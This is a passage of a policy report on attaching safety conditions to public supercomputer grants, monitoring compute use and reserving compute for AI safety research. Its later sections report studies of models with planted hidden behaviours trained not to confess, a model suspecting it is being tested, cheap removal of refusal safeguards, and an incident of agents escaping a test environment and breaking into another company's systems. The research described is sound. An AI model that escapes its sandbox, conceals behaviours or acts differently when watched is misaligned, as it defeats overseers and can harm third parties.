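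Universities and most start-ups would accept this package, but a frontier company would readily refuse it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to perform 1.4 million GPU-hours of computing in about 48 minutes. It might agree to a condition that matched what it already does, but that wouldn't change its behavior.

Small grants give the owner much less to bargain with. The smallest award worth accepting is the cost of the package divided by the price of a GPU-hour, which comes to 95,000 GPU-hours for the university and 320,000 for the start-up. EuroHPC's Fast Lane awards stop at 50,000 hours, worth €100,000, so nobody would take one on these terms. An owner should therefore reserve the full package for large awards and ask small projects only to declare sensitive subjects and promise to report incidents. The few small projects in dangerous fields would need separate treatment.

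The market price also overstates what some users gain. A university department that would never have spent €2.8 million on computing saves less than that. It also receives computing time rather than cash, so it may be unable to pay an evaluator even if the award is worth more to it than the evaluation costs. The supercomputer's owner can solve this by paying the evaluator directly. A €100,000 evaluation would add less than 4% to the value of the award.

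Another free machine with easier terms would weaken an owner's ability to impose safety conditions much more than the commercial market does. If EuroHPC required outside evaluation for its half of LUMI and the participating countries did not, some teams would apply to their own country instead. A shared condition would prevent this, and LUMI's operators already apply the same rule on cutting unused hours to EuroHPC and national projects. A shared safety condition would need agreement among governments, as that rule did.

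The Commission had a lot of bargaining power in the Grand Challenge that it did not use. At €2 an hour, the full prize is worth about €17.5 million. Even if a thorough safety package cost €2 million, that would be only 11% of the prize's value. Domyn had also accepted demanding terms on ownership, openness and languages, and gained prestige as the only winner. The Commission could very likely have required outside evaluation regardless of the threshold and still found a willing developer.

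That power may shrink as Domyn grows. The company is building its own supercomputer, Colosseum, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and says the machine will support models with over a trillion parameters. A developer with its own supercomputer would need public compute less, so it could more easily turn down a grant whose conditions it disliked. The best time to set conditions is therefore when a company is short of compute, which is also when its models are least dangerous.

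### What an owner can do about a breach

LUMI's operators can suspend or close an account without notice if they have a justified reason to suspect misuse. This sanction weakens as a project uses up its award. A team with a €2.8 million award would lose about €2.5 million of computing if its account were closed after it had used 10%, but only €280,000 after it had used 90%. Once training is over, the team can lose only future grants, yet that is when the final model is ready and the most important test results arrive.

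An owner can keep its leverage for longer by releasing hours in stages. If the Commission divided EUROPA's prize into four equal parts, each worth about €4.4 million, it could require Domyn to pass a safety review before receiving the next one. Holding back the hours for the last stages of training, when a developer turns a raw model into a useful assistant, would preserve that leverage almost to the end of training. Reviews would have to be quick, because a team still has to pay its staff while it waits.

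A user whose account is closed may still be able to keep the model. The operators will make a reasonable effort to give departing users a copy of their files on request, within 90 days, whether the account was terminated or cancelled in the ordinary way. This is fair to a researcher who has merely changed jobs. For large models, the supercomputer's owner would need an exception so that a team that refused to test its model could not obtain the weights when it left.

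The financial sanctions are also limited. Users who break LUMI's terms are liable for damage and costs to LUMI. This liability may not cover the market value of the computing they used, and it does not cover harm to the public. A grant agreement could require a developer to repay that value after a serious breach. This would worry an established company, but a start-up that had spent all its money could not pay. Exclusion from future calls may be a better threat for small developers, since Tilde and others repeatedly return for more computing time, but it would have to cover all EuroHPC machines to have much effect.

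Once a developer has published a model's weights, no sanction can bring them back. Users can copy the model, ignore its licence and train away its safeguards. Removing safeguards often takes little computing. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take even less than adapting it to a new language, which researchers have done for Estonian on LUMI. The supercomputer's owner can still demand reports of misuse and refuse time for a more powerful successor, but neither affects the copies already in circulation.

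Owners of public machines might regain some influence by running the model for its users. According to Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), Sharka has proposed spreading this work across all 27 EU countries, building on EuroHPC. An owner that ran EUROPA for millions of people could fix a dangerous fault or switch off a version in its own service. This would protect ordinary users, who rarely host a model themselves, but it would not stop someone determined to misuse the model.

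### Whether to require open release

The Grand Challenge requires openness, which many supporters of public compute would consider the least taxpayers should get. If Domyn kept the model private, it alone would profit from €17.5 million of free computing. Open weights also let governments and companies run a model on their own machines. Italy and Czechia, for instance, have restricted remote use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models while allowing locally hosted versions, according to Marchandon. Independent researchers can also examine an open model for faults that its developer missed or did not disclose.

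The objection is that the developer has to promise to publish before anyone knows what the model can do. Frontier companies usually decide whether to publish only once the model is ready. In October 2026, Meta said that its new Muse Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude, but had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). A public owner that requires publication in advance gives up the option to wait, even in the cases where delay might matter most.

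This risk is probably small for EUROPA. DeepSeek and Alibaba already publish powerful models, and a model trained with a fiftieth of the compute of a frontier run is unlikely to give a criminal much that those do not. The relevant risk is the danger a release adds to what is already available, and the benefits of openness seem clearly larger than that for every model that European public machines have trained so far.

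The balance could change with a Gigafactory, or with a specialised model that has no open equivalent. A biological model can be small, cheap and better at one dangerous task than any general-purpose system. An owner that applied EUROPA's terms to such a project would fund a dangerous tool and require its developer to make it freely available.

Owners can choose to have only parts of a model published. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* counts data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics as parts of a "truly open" model. A developer could publish most of these and withhold the weights until outsiders finished their tests. Researchers could then check how the developer had built and tested the model, but they couldn't examine it as freely as if they had downloaded it. The training data for some biological models would need protection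 too.

A better clause for the next Grand Challenge would require open release by default, but let an independent panel delay release if tests found a serious danger that existing open models did not already pose. The panel should be separate from the Commission, which chose EUROPA as a European flagship and also enforces the AI Act. The Commission would find it hard to recommend a delay after two years of publicity about a European frontier model. The panel would need a deadline for its decision, because a company that had changed its mind about openness could otherwise use an unfinished safety review as an excuse to keep a publicly funded model to itself.

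## Monitoring users and refusing access

Safety conditions have little effect if nobody notices when a user breaks them. The operators of a public supercomputer know a lot about who uses it and how heavily, but much less about what those people are building. They can remove a user quickly, though the written grounds for doing so mostly concern sanctions, security and misuse of the machine.

### What an operator can see

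Before a project runs its first job on LUMI, the operator has the project's purpose on record, and users must register with an email address from their university or company. LUMI may also publish each user's name and organisation, along with the project's description and the amount of computing it has used, which few cloud companies would do with their customers' information.

Once a job starts, the scheduler records how many nodes it uses and for how long. Other systems can measure power consumption, network traffic between nodes and how busy each chip is. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

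These measurements leave out the user's code and training data, which commercial providers normally cannot inspect. Researchers have tried to infer the type of job without seeing either. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on chip-level data could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so real jobs would vary more. Even a 5% error rate would be a problem. If LUMI's operators checked each of the machine's nearly 3,000 projects once, they would get about 150 wrong.

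Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of computation, not necessarily its purpose. For example, two teams might train neural networks of the same design and size, one on Latvian news and the other on virus genomes, and their power use and network traffic would look very similar.

The operators of a public machine could in principle also inspect users' files, which are on their disks. LUMI's terms let its operators access those files for security and maintenance, for example to detect intruders, make backups or reproduce a fault. The terms do not mention checking what a model can do, and an operator would normally have to ask the team about that.

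### How a large training run stands out

An operator can see how much compute a project uses much more easily than what the project is for. The operator can work out a rough upper limit on the compute behind any one model from the chips the project used and the hours it ran. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. Billing records are enough for a first estimate.

By one estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the chip's usual 16-bit speed, about 38,000 would be enough. Either figure exceeds the capacity of any EuroHPC machine, so it is more useful for a public operator to compare such a run with its ordinary projects. By mid-2025, LUMI's projects had used an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours each.

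| Use of LUMI | GPU-hours | Compared with the average project |
|---|---|---|
| Average project | 47,000 | 1 |
| A model with AlphaFold 2's training compute | Under 210,000 | Under 5 times |
| TildeOpen | 1.5 million | 32 times |
| A run of 10^25 FLOP | 21 million | 450 times |

The second and fourth rows assume 35% utilisation. A training run at the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold would take a fifth of LUMI's annual capacity, which is too much to overlook, but a biological model the size of AlphaFold 2 would go unnoticed among climate simulations and chemistry projects.

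Heavy use is also weak evidence that someone is training a single large model, since Muennighoff and colleagues at one point filled most of LUMI by training many small ones. Job records and network traffic can usually distinguish one large model from many small ones, because chips training the same model exchange data constantly.

A determined user could try to disguise a large run or divide it among several providers, though this usually makes the run somewhat less efficient. An operator can fairly easily add up all of a team's jobs on its own machine, but it cannot see what the team is doing elsewhere.

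Training records also don't show what happens to a model after training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to software tools. A team could do this on a supercomputer with an existing open model, and there would be no training run to notice.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues wanted to use this information to enforce AI regulation. Governments often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and a cloud company is in a good position to check those reports, much as a bank checks its customers for signs of money laundering. The paper proposes four roles for compute providers, and a public operator already performs parts of all four.

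| Role | What it involves | What LUMI's operators do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protecting models, data and the machine | Use firewalls, separate network zones and restricted administrator rights | Protection designed for valuable or dangerous models |
| Record-keeping | Keeping data on customers and their use | Record users, purposes and hours | A record of the compute behind each model |
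| Verifying | Checking identities and whether jobs match what users declared | Make project leaders responsible for identity checks; can ask for progress reports | A routine check that a training run matches the plan |
| Enforcing | Limiting or cutting off access | Reject applicants and suspend accounts | A rule for dangerous models |

Record-keeping is the strongest of the four. Security is reasonable for a scientific machine. For example, LUMI (2026) gives each administrator only the access their role requires. But Heim and colleagues think even good commercial security would almost certainly fail against expert attackers with a government's resources.

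Verification is the weakest part of monitoring. LUMI's operators could ask every project above a certain size to declare how many models it will train and how large they will be, then compare the declaration with the usage records. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for commercial providers, who would investigate further only when the two disagree. This would take little extra work on a public machine, because the team has already submitted a research plan.

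The paper also warns that a provider closely tied to a developer has a reason to overlook violations. The concern there was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but public owners can have the same conflict of interest, as the Swiss do with Apertus and the European Commission does with EUROPA. In both cases, an outside inspector would be more convincing.

Much of the paper is about the United States, where Executive Order 14110 would have made cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. The order has since been revoked, but the paper's analysis of what a provider can see does not depend on it.

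### Oversight of the Gigafactories

The Gigafactories will have more formal oversight than LUMI. Under the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, each will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the countries that help to fund it. The operator will need this body's approval before it:

- signs an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security
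- makes a major change to the facility's ownership, control or finances, or moves critical assets out of the EU
- significantly changes the facility's strategic purpose.

The operator must also screen its users. EuroHPC JU applies this duty to the whole facility "without exception", including capacity that an anchor customer manages or resells. If Microsoft rented half of a Gigafactory, someone would have to screen Microsoft's customers in that half, even though none of them had received public money. This is unusually wide reach for a public buyer that will pay for only a minority of the computing time.

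The effectiveness of the screening will depend on details that EuroHPC has largely left to the bidders, who must each describe their own mechanism. The governance body will regularly monitor what types of users the facility has and how the operator checks their eligibility. If it finds the checks too weak, it may "suggest" additional measures rather than order them.

The regulation also requires the facility's host to submit, by 31 January each year, an audit report and data on how users spent the EU's access time in the previous financial year. At the prices assumed earlier, the EU's own hours would be about 5–12% of a minimum-sized facility in its first phase, so the usage data will leave out most of what happens there. A training run in January might not appear in the data until a year later, which is too late to stop it but soon enough to check whether the EU got the hours it paid for.

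A Gigafactory operator will see more of what customers do on some services than on others. Customers who rent bare hardware will run their own software, as LUMI's users do. Customers of the ready-made services will use models that the operator supplies, so the operator will know which model each customer is using. Aitta already lets users choose from models that CSC provides. An operator can withdraw a dangerous model from such a service. But monitoring individual requests is more intrusive than counting GPU-hours, because people's questions to a model can reveal a great deal about them.

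### When an operator can refuse

The Gigafactory rules do not list a model's danger as a ground for refusing access. The governance body could argue that a non-EU company's dangerous model threatened the EU's security, and that argument might well succeed. It could not use the same power against a French company training the same model, because the approval rule covers only access agreements with non-EU entities.

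LUMI's operators have broader discretion over applicants. They can reject an application for an account, and the terms do not limit the reasons. They could turn away a dangerous project, but they have no duty to look for such projects and no published procedure for judging them. Once a project has started, they can withdraw access only if there is unauthorised use or a justified suspicion that someone has broken the terms. If a team trained exactly the model in its approved plan and then found that it was dangerous, it would not break the terms by continuing.

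The AI Act does not fill this gap. Ansari notes that compute thresholds like the Act's place obligations on the developer and target the trained model. A computing centre that only hosts the training run does not become the model's provider, so it does not take on the provider's duty to test the model. The centre could tell the Commission if it noticed a run above 10^25 FLOP that the developer had failed to report, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not require it to.

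### Sanctions in practice

When operators restrict access, they cite sanctions and export controls far more explicitly than AI risk. In June 2025, CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) barred people from using its research services in sanctioned countries or while affiliated with organisations operating there. CSC also strengthened its network monitoring to block connections from those countries. LUMI adopted nearly identical terms in February 2026.

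Other centres use different criteria. Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, NAISS (2026), allows people to use its services only while they are in the EU or other listed countries, so a Swedish professor may lose access while travelling elsewhere. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, restricts access for people whose country of origin is on the sanctions map and for users who are in embargoed countries (*Export Control*). It also classifies projects by whether their use is civil or military.

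These rules show that public operators can screen every user and enforce exclusions when the law gives them a clear test, such as a list of countries. Operators have no comparable list of dangerous models, and there appears to be no public case of a European supercomputing centre refusing a project because of what its AI model might do.

### The 2020 intrusions

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe. Britain's national machine, ARCHER in Edinburgh, went offline on 11 May. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites a *Spiegel* journalist who counted at least nine attacked machines in Germany, six of them offline at the time. Security staff quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said the attackers used stolen login credentials to move from one centre to the next.

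The attackers' motive is still unclear. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centres, said some of the affected facilities had cryptocurrency-mining malware. The University of Edinburgh denied that mining was involved at ARCHER and said it had found no evidence of any effect on research or personal data, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, suspects the mining may have been camouflage.

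The best account of how an operator copes with such an attack is Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). In the attack he describes, experienced researchers held accounts on as many machines as they could, which gave the intruders a path from one machine to another. Many users logged in with a digital key stored on their own computer, and administrators could not tell whether users had protected the key with a passphrase.

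Bath had no incident plan for its supercomputer, and the machine's manager was on paternity leave. He forwarded the first warning late on 11 May under an uninformative subject line, and some of the team's later emails about the attack went to spam. About 40 hours after the first warning, staff announced that the machine was offline. They restored it nine days later, still without knowing how the intruders had gained administrator rights. Davenport says the wider academic community had not found out by June 2026 either.

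Forty hours is a long time when an intruder could copy a valuable AI model's weights in minutes. The attack also showed that usage records can be unreliable. The intruders used real users' accounts, and investigators found what was probably a tool for altering log files, so the records could have named the wrong person or left out some activity.

Some practices changed after the attack. ARCHER's operators replaced every password and key, and required users to log in with both a password and a passphrase-protected key, according to IT Pro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*. Bath made the affected users change their main university passwords. It had been updating its machine only about once a year, because emptying it of week-long jobs was so disruptive. Its next system has duplicate login servers, which should make updates easier. In 2026, Davenport was still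 calling for a national rethink of emergency communications. ARCHER had learned of the attack through a chain of informal warnings from Germany, and universities outside the right mailing lists had heard even less.

### Objections to closer monitoring

Much of the work on a public supercomputer is confidential. Drug companies use LUMI, and researchers do not want rivals to see unpublished results. Heim and colleagues agree that routine access to customers' code and data would be unacceptable. They defend monitoring usage records partly on the grounds that frontier training involves only a few large companies and that data protection law protects individuals more than companies. This defence is weaker for a public machine, where many users are individual academics and job logs record the work of named people.

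Supercomputer operators could avoid examining most projects closely by reviewing only those above a size limit, such as a million GPU-hours. Users of LUMI had consumed 140 million GPU-hours across nearly 3,000 projects by mid-2025, so at most 140 projects could have exceeded that limit. Users with small projects in sensitive fields would still have to declare their subject.

Newer chips may eventually allow closer checks with less intrusion. Some, including the H100, have a protected area in which a user can run a program and prove a particular fact about it, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated this method for checking AI training in ordinary use.

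Academic freedom is harder to protect. Sanctions rules already exclude some people because of where they come from or where they are, regardless of what they study. Reviewing projects for danger would at least take the work into account, but it could also discourage legitimate research. For example, a team studying how a model might help someone make a weapon, so that developers can prevent it, may submit an application that looks alarming. Reviewers would need to ask about safeguards before refusing access, and researchers would need to know the criteria in advance.

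Vague criteria would also make political misuse easier. A government could cite the EU's "interests" and "autonomy" to refuse almost any foreign company it disliked, and a minister could describe a critic's research as a security risk. Written reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal would help. LUMI's terms offer rejected applicants neither, although they give the Helsinki district court jurisdiction over disputes. The EU's Court of Justice will hear disputes under a Gigafactory's hosting agreement, but that agreement is between EuroHPC and the facility's lead company, so it gives rejected users no obvious right of appeal.

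Supercomputer staff are also rarely experts in AI safety, and few could judge whether a biological model is dangerous. LUMI's operators could refer worrying AI projects to a national AI safety body or the Commission's AI Office, just as they report suspected export breaches to Finland's foreign ministry. This would work only if that body answered within days, since the project's computing time and staff funding would be running out.

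A team that one operator refuses can still take its project elsewhere. At the illustrative price of €1.50 per GPU-hour, the computing for a model of AlphaFold 2's size would cost at most about €310,000, which a well-funded team could pay a cloud company. Refusal would delay such a team and might make it harder to monitor, because the new provider would know less about the project than the public owner did. Heim and colleagues therefore want countries to adopt common rules, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. EuroHPC could start on a smaller scale by having its computing centres tell one another when they refuse a project on safety grounds, provided the team could see the reasons and challenge them.

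## Reserving compute for safety research and government testing

The owner of a public supercomputer can reserve computing time for AI safety research or for the government's own tests of AI models. Experts who wrote to the British government's *Future of compute review* wanted extra academic compute to go especially to fields such as AI safety and security, partly so that outsiders could scrutinise commercial research. Reserving compute for safety researchers helps only if they are short of it, and some need very little.

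### How much compute safety research needs

Testing a finished model on a fixed set of questions takes little compute. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Testing 160 reward models took about 30 GPU-hours.

AI agents cost more to test because an agent may take dozens of steps on each task, and each step needs at least one call to the model. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images, costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model. Anyone developing an agent may need dozens of passes, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising prices strain small academic groups. Most of this money goes to AI companies for the use of closed models, which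 run only where the companies allow, so cash or credits would reduce the bill but free time on Isambard-AI would not.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They need the model's weights, so outsiders mostly work on open models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One group of experiments, on two open models, took at least 368 GPU-hours, and more if any had to be rerun.

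Some researchers plant faults in models to test which methods can detect them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. For each version, they trained a small add-on and left the model's original parameters unchanged. One training method used 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. If each document had 1,000 tokens, training on them once would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 13 GPU-hours on an H100 at 35% utilisation. Even if the real training was ten times less efficient, all 56 models would have taken under 8,000 GPU-hours.

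The search for the planted faults relied on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent based on it investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for over 11,000 investigations in total. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58% with the best tool.

Training models from scratch takes far more compute. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Geodesic Research, a British safety group, tested whether a model behaves worse if its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. It trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on Isambard's chips, using about 20,000 GPU-hours ($35,000) for each. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate at which the model chose a misaligned action in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which also aimed to build in good behaviour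 from the start, used smaller models. Training one with 1.7 billion parameters took 790 GPU-hours, and training one with 3 billion took 6,300.

### Repeating results and testing larger models

Chance affects the result of a training run, so researchers should ideally repeat it with different random starting points, called seeds. Geodesic did not have the resources to do this for its 6.9-billion-parameter models. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe training data in image generators, could repeat runs because each took only about 120 GPU-hours. Eight of its 21 runs repeated two of the experimental conditions with new seeds.

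A later Geodesic project shows why it matters to repeat experiments. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested whether developers can confine bad behaviour to a special mode, marked by an invented word, so that it does not spread to the model's normal behaviour. In its reinforcement learning experiments, most versions of the method worked with some random seeds and failed with others, so a team that ran one of these versions only once could easily have reported a success. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with five seeds would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, a fourteenth of the largest award in UKRI's 2026 open call.

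The same project shows why some safety work needs a large machine. When Geodesic trained models to give risky advice, the method had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters, worked at 120 billion, and gave mixed results at 550 billion. The team had tuned its settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, which may explain much of the difference, but a safety method that works on a small model still may not work on a large one. At 16 bytes per parameter, training every part of a 550-billion-parameter model needs 8.8 terabytes of memory, which exceeds the combined memory of 90 Isambard-AI chips. A university department with eight GPUs cannot start such a run, even if it would be short.

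### What the British government provides

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own tests follow no common standard, and that some national security tests require secret knowledge, so only governments can run them.

The institute has a claim on Isambard-AI's computing time. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* say the machine should support research on reducing frontier risks, "particularly AI safety", and name the government taskforce that became the institute among the public bodies it serves. A 2024 slide from STFC, a British research funder, lists the institute among the holders of shares in Isambard's capacity, but doesn't give the size of each share. The institute also passes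 some of its time on to others. *Inoculation Midtraining* credits it with giving Geodesic access to Isambard-AI, and the team says the work would have been impossible without that support. British safety researchers can therefore get access through the institute, even though the large AIRR calls don't list safety as a priority. But the institute has to know and like their work, which makes this route harder for newcomers than applying to an open call.

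AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. At its launch in 2025, the UK government promised grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). At an illustrative £1.50 per GPU-hour, £5 million would buy about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about 8% of what Isambard-AI delivers in a year.

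According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round delivered over £27 million to more than 60 projects. AISI says the fund "can offer" cloud credits and API credits, which pay for using a company's models, but it does not say how much of the £5 million researchers have received. In February 2026, GovConExec reported that a second round should open that summer. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

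The credits are useful for researchers who need closed models, but they leave the government with little control over the hardware. AWS also helps fund the project, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have good reasons to pay for alignment research, but a group that wants to investigate one of them may prefer time on a public machine.

### The United States and the EU

The first call for projects under the American NAIRR pilot gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with topics such as testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. Teams had to finish within six months and make all their results public. The publication requirement would be awkward for a team that found a new way around a model's safeguards and wanted to give the developer time to fix the flaw first.

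The first round supported 35 projects, 27 of them on machines funded by the National Science Foundation, according to the US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Not all were about safety. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement, SDSC (2024), mentions language model safety and security, privacy, and the use of AI in particular sciences. Safety had been the pilot's first theme, but a later list of priorities, in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, groups it with cancer treatment, infrastructure, manufacturing and the environment.

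The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Under its old name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release. That November, it set up a taskforce on national security risks with other parts of the government, including the Energy Department and its national laboratories. The laboratories suit this work because they have large computers and staff cleared to handle nuclear secrets. However, the agreements with developers are voluntary, and a supercomputer does not help CAISI if a developer refuses to give it access to a model.

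The EU has stronger legal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when it suspects a systemic risk or cannot otherwise check that the developer is complying. The Commission can require access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office could test open models on EuroHPC's machines without a new programme, since EuroHPC's Governing Board can award some computing time without a call for proposals.

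### The gap between universities and companies

Surveys confirm that many academics are short of compute, but their findings differ on how much this matters. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond. The paper also showed that four GPUs could train a billion-parameter language model in 18 days, so academics can do more than people often assume. In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, respondents were more concerned about a shortage of skilled people than about compute.

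Since then, academics who win time on public machines have been able to run much larger projects. Four GPUs running all year provide about 35,000 GPU-hours, so the largest award in UKRI's 2026 open call equals 40 years of work on such a system. Training one of Geodesic's 6.9-billion-parameter models on four similar chips would take nearly seven months. But companies' compute has grown even faster, and the agents that safety researchers now want to study take much more compute to test than the chatbots of 2023. Although more academics can probably do useful experiments than before, fewer can experiment on anything close to a frontier model.

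### What 5% of a national machine would buy

Reserving 5% of the roughly 43 million GPU-hours that Isambard-AI delivers in a year would provide

0.05 × 43 million ≈ 2.15 million GPU-hours,

which is about £3.2 million of computing at £1.50 per GPU-hour. The table shows how many times this would pay for different kinds of safety work. The figures come from the projects above, except that the test of a large open model assumes 16 chips working for a week. Some projects used slightly different chips, so the results are approximate.

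| Work | GPU-hours each | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 160 reward models once | 30 | 72,000 |
| A group of interpretability experiments | 368 | 5,800 |
| Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 790 | 2,700 |
| The 21 training runs on unsafe image data | 2,581 | 830 |
| A week's testing of a 500-billion-parameter open model | 2,700 | 800 |
| Training a 3-billion-parameter model | 6,300 | 340 |
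| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 20,000 | 107 |
| All the experiments behind RewardBench 2 | 55,000 | 39 |

A 5% reserve is more than British researchers could sensibly use for evaluations and interpretability. To use all of it on testing open models, each of AISI's more than 100 technical staff would have to design and interpret about eight large evaluations a year. The reserve is generous but easier to justify for training experiments, where it would cover about twenty studies that each trained one of Geodesic's models with five seeds.

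The reserve would take computing time from other users. It equals 27% of the 8 million GPU-hours in UKRI's 2026 open call, so fusion, medical and materials researchers would notice the loss. A government could start with 1% or 2%, release hours still unclaimed after a few months, and increase the reserve if good safety projects had to wait.

### Helping safety research advance faster

Sastry and colleagues base their case for directing compute on differential technological development, the idea that society can reduce the risks of new technologies by developing protective ones first. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so people will eventually reach dangerous capabilities on hardware that no government could reasonably control. Until then, governments can use the large machines they control to prepare defences. Subsidised compute may also help if safe AI systems cost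 more to build than unsafe ones, a difference sometimes called a safety tax.

The difference in scale between the two kinds of research strengthens this argument. With the chips they used at the end of 2025, the five frontier developers would together use up the 5% reserve in about 21 minutes, so giving it to them would hardly speed up capability research. For a group like Geodesic, it would be enough for a hundred models. Public machines are small, which makes them a weak way to influence frontier companies directly, but their size matters much less here.

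Faster research makes AI safer only if developers use the results. Some of Geodesic's findings would be easy to adopt. Adding the helpful text only at the end of a model's initial training worked almost as well as adding it throughout. After further training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% with the late addition and 13.2% with the text added throughout. By the usual rule of thumb, this last stage took only about 33 GPU-hours per model. The method reduced average scores on capability tests by two to four percentage points, which a company might not accept.

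OpenAI published a study of a related method in March 2026, two months after *Alignment Pretraining* appeared, and Anthropic published one in May. Both companies may well have started their work independently. But published research is probably the most realistic way for a public supercomputer to change what a frontier developer does, because the developer can copy a method that works without applying for time or accepting any conditions.

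### Safety work that also improves capabilities

Compute reserved for safety can also improve commercial products. RewardBench 2 used much of its 55,000 GPU-hours to train reward models, including about 120 with 8 billion parameters. Better reward models can make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but they can also make it more pleasant, more accurate and easier to sell. Researchers who learn to train large models on a safety grant can also take those skills to a company that puts speed ahead of safety.

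This matters little at the frontier because the amount of compute is so small, but it does matter for how an owner allocates a limited reserve. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for better reward models. They have less reason to pay for independent tests of their claims, repeat other people's experiments, or plant faults in models to see whether auditors find them. An owner could give this work priority and ask each applicant what a developer would do differently if the project succeeded. Without that question, many teams will probably relabel ordinary AI research as safety research.

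### Access to closed models

Compute is of little use to a tester who cannot examine the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices under restrictions that a supercomputer would not have removed. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

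AISI faces a milder version of the same problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research, and found no instance of it. They could read the Claude models' full reasoning, but not GPT-5's. A model may mention in its reasoning that it suspects a test, as an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting. Without the full reasoning, testers cannot tell as easily whether a model is behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested. If a company refuses to give AISI any early access, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

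Goyal and colleagues also measured how far extra compute can make up for limited access to a model. They trained small detector programs for three auditing tasks, varying the detector's size, the number of queries it could send and its access to the model's inner workings. More queries and a larger detector helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive in catching a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Lie detection improved greatly with access to one internal layer, but further layers added little.

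These results have little bearing on supercomputers, because "compute" in the study means the size of the detector. The largest had only 200,000 parameters, few enough to train on a laptop. AuditBench also complicates the case for internal access. Its best tools only sent the model a wide variety of prompts, and they beat every tool that examined the model's internals. The two studies set different problems, since Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled examples, while the AuditBench agent was not told what kind of fault to look for. In both, though, the auditor could question the model freely, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do.

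Public compute therefore can't replace a legal right to test closed models, but it is useful for developing the tests. Researchers can plant a fault in an open model, learn which methods find it, and then apply those methods to any closed models they can access. They can also study large open models directly, as Geodesic did with Nvidia's Nemotron.

### The supply of skilled people

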